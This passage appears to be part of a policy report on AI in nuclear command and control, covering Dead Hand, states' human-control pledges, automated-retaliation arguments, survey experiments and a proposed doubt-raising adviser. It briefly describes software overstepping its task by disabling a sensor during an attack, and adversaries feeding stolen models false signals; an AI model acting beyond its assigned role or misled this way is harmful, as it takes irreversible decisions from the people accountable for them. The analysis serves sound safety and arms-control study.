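No state admits to letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but armed forces are using or buying it for earlier steps. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish peace research institute, reports that China has built AI for decision-making and situational awareness into radars, early-warning platforms and a bomber. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp revisited their earlier work on the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). They told War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and is making some use of AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers.

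Defense News reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, also wanted AI to identify threats in space and from missiles. According to Agahi, the software would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. That could help with a faint track that no single sensor detects clearly. But if officers saw only the combined result, they could not check one sensor against another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes an earlier request from the same unit for sensors that can distinguish decoys from real missiles.

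### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automatic nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which it built during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Someone switched the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If they detected one, the system checked its communications link to the Soviet leadership.
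4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were dead too, and gave a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

Perimeter was a rule-based system that waited for explosions instead of relying on a warning. Sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it, and an earthquake would have shaken the seismic sensors without producing radiation. Its weak point was that a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could have set off the sensors and cut the link to the leadership at the same moment. The officer in the bunker would then have had to work out, with very little other information, whether the country was at war.

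Accounts disagree about whether Soviet designers ever went beyond plans for a version of Perimeter without the officer. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that the system was still on duty, but Russia has not published how it works now. Nobody outside the Russian government can say whether it contains any learned software.

### What states have promised

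The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists commitments to human control from seven of the nine nuclear states. A year earlier, SIPRI (2025) put the number at just over half. One important difference between the commitments is whether they cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons or also the information behind it.

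| State | What it has said | Does this cover information given to leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom, France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, with the United States) | Yes |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) | No |
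| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) | Not explicitly |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use; endorsed the 2024 Seoul declaration | Yes, through the Seoul declaration |
| Israel, North Korea | No commitment listed | |

These commitments are recent and legally weak. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Pentagon staff found the idea odd when he proposed such a commitment in 2021. It first appeared in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy. Congress added its own version in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear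 use.

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control in November 2024. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence, but would not call it an agreement. Lawfare, an American legal publication, notes that President Trump is not known to have rescinded the statement. Fortune (2024) reported that China had declined to sign the broader Seoul declaration two months before the statement.

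Nuclear states are warier of rules that others write. In the UN General Assembly, 118 states voted for resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, and nine voted against. The nine included the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Their votes suggest that these governments prefer promises that they can word and interpret themselves, but do not mean that they want machines to launch their missiles.

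### What the promises leave out

A state could keep all these promises and still let software produce most of what its president learns about an attack. Suppose one program deletes tracks it classifies as noise, a second labels the remaining tracks as missiles, and a language model writes the summary. An officer approves the summary within the three minutes available, and the president decides. One person has informed the decision and another has made it, but both have seen only evidence that software selected.

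According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, "human in the loop" used to mean in practice that people verified and analysed the information from the warning system as well as making launch decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes a minimum standard under which leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The report about the Chinese ship in 2026 would have failed the first condition, because its standard format hid the chatbot's role. Having enough time is the hardest condition to meet, because no government can lengthen a missile's flight.

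In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative also argues that human control over launch is not enough, because AI in intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support can already affect how leaders interpret a warning. It calls on every nuclear state to hold fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. The organisation warns that both assumptions may fail for AI, and that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations.

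The European Leadership Network (2026) asked the five nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement supporting such reviews. A review would be a good way to find unnoticed connections, such as two warning displays that depend on the same filtering software, but it could not force a government to pay for the remedy. Before 1979, for example, officials refused NORAD a separate test computer. Learned software also changes with each retraining, so a review every few years might describe a version no longer in use.

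### Arguments for delegating more

Very few specialists want a computer to launch nuclear weapons, but some arguments for it deserve a proper answer. The most obvious is lack of time. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders too little time to respond, and concluded that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

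Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, puts missile flight times at eight to 35 minutes. In Blair's schedule, the duty teams give their first verdict at minute 4, and launching land-based missiles takes another two minutes. With an eight-minute flight, that leaves two minutes to reach the president, explain the options and get a decision. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, wrote that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". A supporter of delegation can argue that if human approval is worth so little under such pressure, removing it loses little and gains two minutes.

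However, a computer can save only the time that people spend talking, because it cannot make a radar detect a missile below the horizon. A computer that fired in the first minutes would often have only infrared evidence, which gave a 9% probability of a real attack even in the crisis of the worked example. The deadline also applies only to weapons that a country must fire or lose. Submarines at sea can wait, so making them harder to find would relieve the time pressure without automation. This option is less useful to a state with few missiles and no submarines on patrol.

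Another argument is that frightened or tired people make mistakes that software would not. A program on the Vincennes would have read the airliner's height correctly, and it would not have feared punishment for hesitating. This is a good reason to have software check what people report, but it does not show that software should decide when to fire.

More human judgement is another possible remedy. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a declaration in which a group of Nobel laureates asked nuclear states to allow more time for decisions and to require at least two people for any use of nuclear force. If two officers judged independently and each accepted one false alarm in ten, both would accept only one in 100. If both relied on the same false display, the second officer would add almost no protection against false alarms.

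Better filtering is the most persuasive argument for giving machines more to do, because American operators already face about 1,200 false alarms for every real missile event. Messmer thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. McGuire goes further and wants AI throughout nuclear warning and communications, though he says "pressing the button must stay with the president". Keeping that decision separate may be harder than he implies, because if the software misses an attack or reports one that isn't happening, the president will decide based on that error. The benefits of filtering are a reason to automate filtering, but they don't justify automating the launch decision.

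Automated retaliation could also survive an attack that killed the national leaders. An enemy who knew this would have less to gain from attacking them. The system could also make leaders more patient, because they would not need to launch on a doubtful warning if retaliation were certain even after their deaths. These benefits depend on the enemy knowing about the system and on the system working the first time anyone needs it. A state can also arrange for people to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to officers in various circumstances. Those officers might misuse their authority, but they could also notice that the war had ended or had never begun.

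### Automated threats

An aggressor might want an automatic launch system for a different reason, to make its threats more believable. A threat of nuclear war against another nuclear state is usually hard to take seriously because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out regardless. A leader who switched on such a system would be like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

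Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, President Putin threatened a nuclear strike but kept the decision to himself. In another, AI would launch the strike automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

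In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, the automated version raised the estimated probability of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat rose from 10.9% to 20%. The wording had emphasised that a computer would have the final say, so Schwartz and Horowitz removed that emphasis from a second survey of about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

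The third survey, of 117 members of Parliament, had a different result. The MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely whether the threat was automated (39.1%) or not (38.5%), but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two untested explanations: the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or they may have found it easier to justify backing down.

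The surveys suggest that automation could be tempting, but give little reason to think that it would work reliably. Respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a real state would struggle to prove this because it would not share its code, and that it might bluff. They oppose such systems and recommend an international ban, though they concede that it may be impossible to verify compliance.

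Sensor errors would also make the threat in the experiment extremely dangerous to carry out. Russia's software would have to recognise a NATO strike aircraft among all the other aircraft in a war zone. Patriot's software and the Iranian operator near Tehran failed at similar tasks, and each mistake by Russia's software could cause a nuclear strike.

### Arguments against, and how far they go

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises the most basic objection, which is that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. Supporters of AI can reply that human officers have no experience of one either, and that engineers can simulate attacks. But those simulations depend on guesses about the enemy's plans. A person who is unsure about those plans can wait or ask questions unless procedures prevent it, while an automatic system can do so only if its designers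 allowed for that.

Critics also fear losing the human judgement that stopped earlier mistakes. Nathan Orlando's *Salvific User Error* (*Survival*, 2026) examines the role of that judgement in averting nuclear use. Software could have made the comparisons that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, so those cases are weaker evidence for relying on people than they first seem. But human judgement includes more than assessing evidence. Petrov said that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. Such reluctance can protect against unforeseen faults because it does not depend on identifying them, but it might also make an officer hesitate during a real attack.

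Sankaran gives another example, from November 1983, when parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war. Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended that US forces not raise their readiness in response. A later American intelligence review called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because Perroots did not know how worried Soviet leaders were. The example supports keeping people who can choose to do nothing, but it is poor evidence that they understand the situation better than a machine would.

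A more technical concern is that if every command post used the same model, they could all reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Buying different systems from different companies might not prevent this, because those systems could have been trained on the same simulations.

The Soviet Union had an early problem of this sort with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Its output therefore reflected the leaders' suspicions while appearing to come from a separate source. Schwartz and Horowitz consider this one cause of the Soviet alarm over Able Archer.

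An enemy could also deceive the software. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI would need to resist manipulated inputs before anyone could trust it with nuclear decisions, and that building AI that does so has proved very difficult. People are easy to deceive too, but an enemy who steals a copy of a program can try a million false signals on it until one works, which they cannot do with an officer. Keeping separate sensors and physical checks would make such deception harder, though not impossible.

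Even a suspected weakness could be dangerous. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which some teams could hack the other side's nuclear command system. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the teams with that ability launched a nuclear attack. The weakness may have tempted players to strike before their opponent could respond, though it was in computer networks, not in a learned system.

Finally, two automatic systems could react to each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm raises the odds of an attack estimated by country A's software from 1:1,000 to 1:20. The software automatically disperses A's mobile missiles. Country B's software detects this and disperses B's missiles. If A's software treats B's dispersal as 20 times more likely before an attack than otherwise, its estimated odds rise to 1:1. But B's software would have responded to A's dispersal this way whether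 or not B was planning an attack, so the response is almost no evidence of one, and the odds should have stayed near 1:20.

People can make this mistake too, and software could in principle allow for the effects of its own actions. The automatic version is worse because it is faster. In the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes. Prices recovered, but the damage from a nuclear exchange could not be reversed in the same way. In 1983 Perroots interrupted a similar cycle by leaving American forces as they were. Designers could build in a pause or a limit on automatic alerts, though a state that feared a surprise attack might remove both. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that rivals could discuss agreements on human involvement in early warning, which might at least reassure each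 side that such pauses exist.

Opposition to automatic launch extends beyond arms-control groups. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. He still wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate.

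### Five tasks compared

In a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby finds that the implications of AI vary greatly between uses such as communication, early warning, decision support and automated retaliation. The arguments above also apply very differently from task to task.

| Task | Time available | Data for training and testing | Can an error be undone? | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
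| Filtering tracks | Seconds | Thousands of tracks a month, but no nuclear attack | Yes, if operators can still see rejected tracks | Mainly physical, with a record of past tracks |
| Checking sensor health | Continuous in normal use; minutes during an alarm | Plenty of routine readings and artificial faults; few examples of new faults | Usually, unless the software disables a working sensor during an attack | Physical and historical |
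| Attack assessment | About three minutes for the first American verdict | False alarms, test launches and simulations; no nuclear attack | Yes, until somebody acts on it irreversibly | Physical, historical and contextual |
| Firing at an incoming missile | Seconds to minutes | Test targets and some combat | No, though a miss may allow another shot | Mainly physical, plus the identity of nearby aircraft |
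| Firing nuclear weapons in retaliation | Minutes under launch on warning; longer if the weapons can survive | Exercises and simulations only | No | All three, plus a judgement about the consequences |

Checking sensor health is probably the easiest of these tasks to justify. Engineers can insert thousands of faults and count the software's errors, and a false warning about a sensor usually leads only to an inspection. The danger is that software may act on its diagnosis. If it diagnoses overheating and switches off a satellite that is recording a real attack, it has made part of the attack assessment, a task it was not assigned.

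Filtering is reversible only if rejected tracks stay on a secondary display, which means the filter would save less labour than intended. Attack assessment can remain reversible for a few minutes, as long as it leads only to telephone calls and crews going to their stations.

### Intercepting a missile and retaliating

Intercepting a missile and retaliating for an attack require different judgements. A ship's gun has to determine whether an object is about to hit the ship. It does not matter who launched the object or why, because the crew would want to destroy even a stray missile from a friendly ship. Before retaliating with nuclear weapons, a state needs to know that the attack is real, who is responsible and whether a nuclear response would be better than the alternatives.

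The odds needed to justify firing also depend heavily on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that being hit is 10,000 times worse for a ship than wasting some ammunition. If no aircraft could be in the way, the gun should fire whenever the odds of a missile exceed 1 to 10,000. If the object might be an airliner, and shooting one down would be as bad as being hit, the odds must exceed 1 to 1. The earlier example of nuclear retaliation required odds of more than 100 to 1, based on sensors that face far rarer attacks.

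Interception also has a real deadline, because holding fire until an attack is confirmed would let the incoming weapon hit the gun. A state faces a deadline for retaliation only if it cannot safely wait. Messmer's warning about Patriot's mistakes in 2003 still applies to interception, because even a defensive weapon can kill the wrong people.

The difference becomes less clear for interceptors in space. Space Systems Command, the US Space Force's procurement branch, is developing interceptors that could hit missiles during boost, when their motors are still burning, as well as later in flight. It says these defences must include AI because the threats are so fast, and plans a demonstration by 2028. A long-range missile's motors burn for about three to five minutes, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile.

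Early in a flight, software may not be able to determine where a rocket is going. A satellite launch or research rocket could resemble an attack, as the Norwegian rocket did in 1995. If an interceptor destroyed another country's satellite launcher, that country might interpret this as the first move in a nuclear war, although the interception would not start one by itself. Automatic interception at this distance therefore requires launch notices and other contextual knowledge that Phalanx does not need.

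### An adviser that may only object

Sankaran proposes a much more limited role for AI in nuclear command. He wants an algorithm that could find reasons to think no launch is happening, even when everyone fears an attack. It would be trained on past false alarms and would check the alarm from several perspectives, not only technical ones. Since it could only cast doubt, it could never start a war by reporting an attack that nobody else had detected.

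The restriction is less effective than it looks, because the adviser's silence is also evidence. If the adviser is as accurate as the model in the earlier example, it objects to 90% of false alarms and 10% of real attacks. Its silence in the crisis would then raise the probability of an attack from 9% to about 47%. Officers who had learned to rely on its objections might find its silence frightening. A fault that disabled the adviser would have the same effect unless the display clearly showed that the adviser was out of service.

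The opposite danger is that the adviser persuades officers to dismiss a real attack. In the crisis where radar independently confirmed the warning, the probability of an attack was 99%. An objection from the adviser would lower it to about 92%, which might stop a president from launching on warning. A country with submarines at sea could still retaliate after the first explosions, but one that depended on missiles in silos might lose most of its weapons.

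If there were one attack and 1,000 false alarms in 1,000 years, as assumed earlier, the adviser would correctly object to about 900 of the false alarms and have a one-in-ten chance of wrongly objecting to the real attack. Many of those 900 objections would be unnecessary, because officers already recognise most false alarms. An enemy who knew the system could design an attack to provoke an objection, which could raise the chance of a wrong objection well above one in ten.

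Training only on past false alarms would make the problem worse, because the adviser could learn to object every time. Engineers would also have to include simulated attacks.

A safer advisory system would raise specific doubts that an officer could check. It might report that a satellite is facing sunlit cloud, that a radar cannot yet detect the missiles, or that two reports came through the same ground station. An officer could quickly check the last of these doubts by telephoning a radar site that uses a different route. The system should not be able to delete an alarm or delay reversible precautions, such as moving leaders to safety. When it finds no reason to doubt an alarm, it should say so and list the checks it could not perform, so that officers do not mistake missing data for evidence of an attack.

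The same design could help in conventional air defence, although crews have less time to consider an objection. On the Vincennes, a vague warning that the aircraft might be civilian had already failed, but "recorded height is increasing" would have been enough to contradict the report of a diving fighter.
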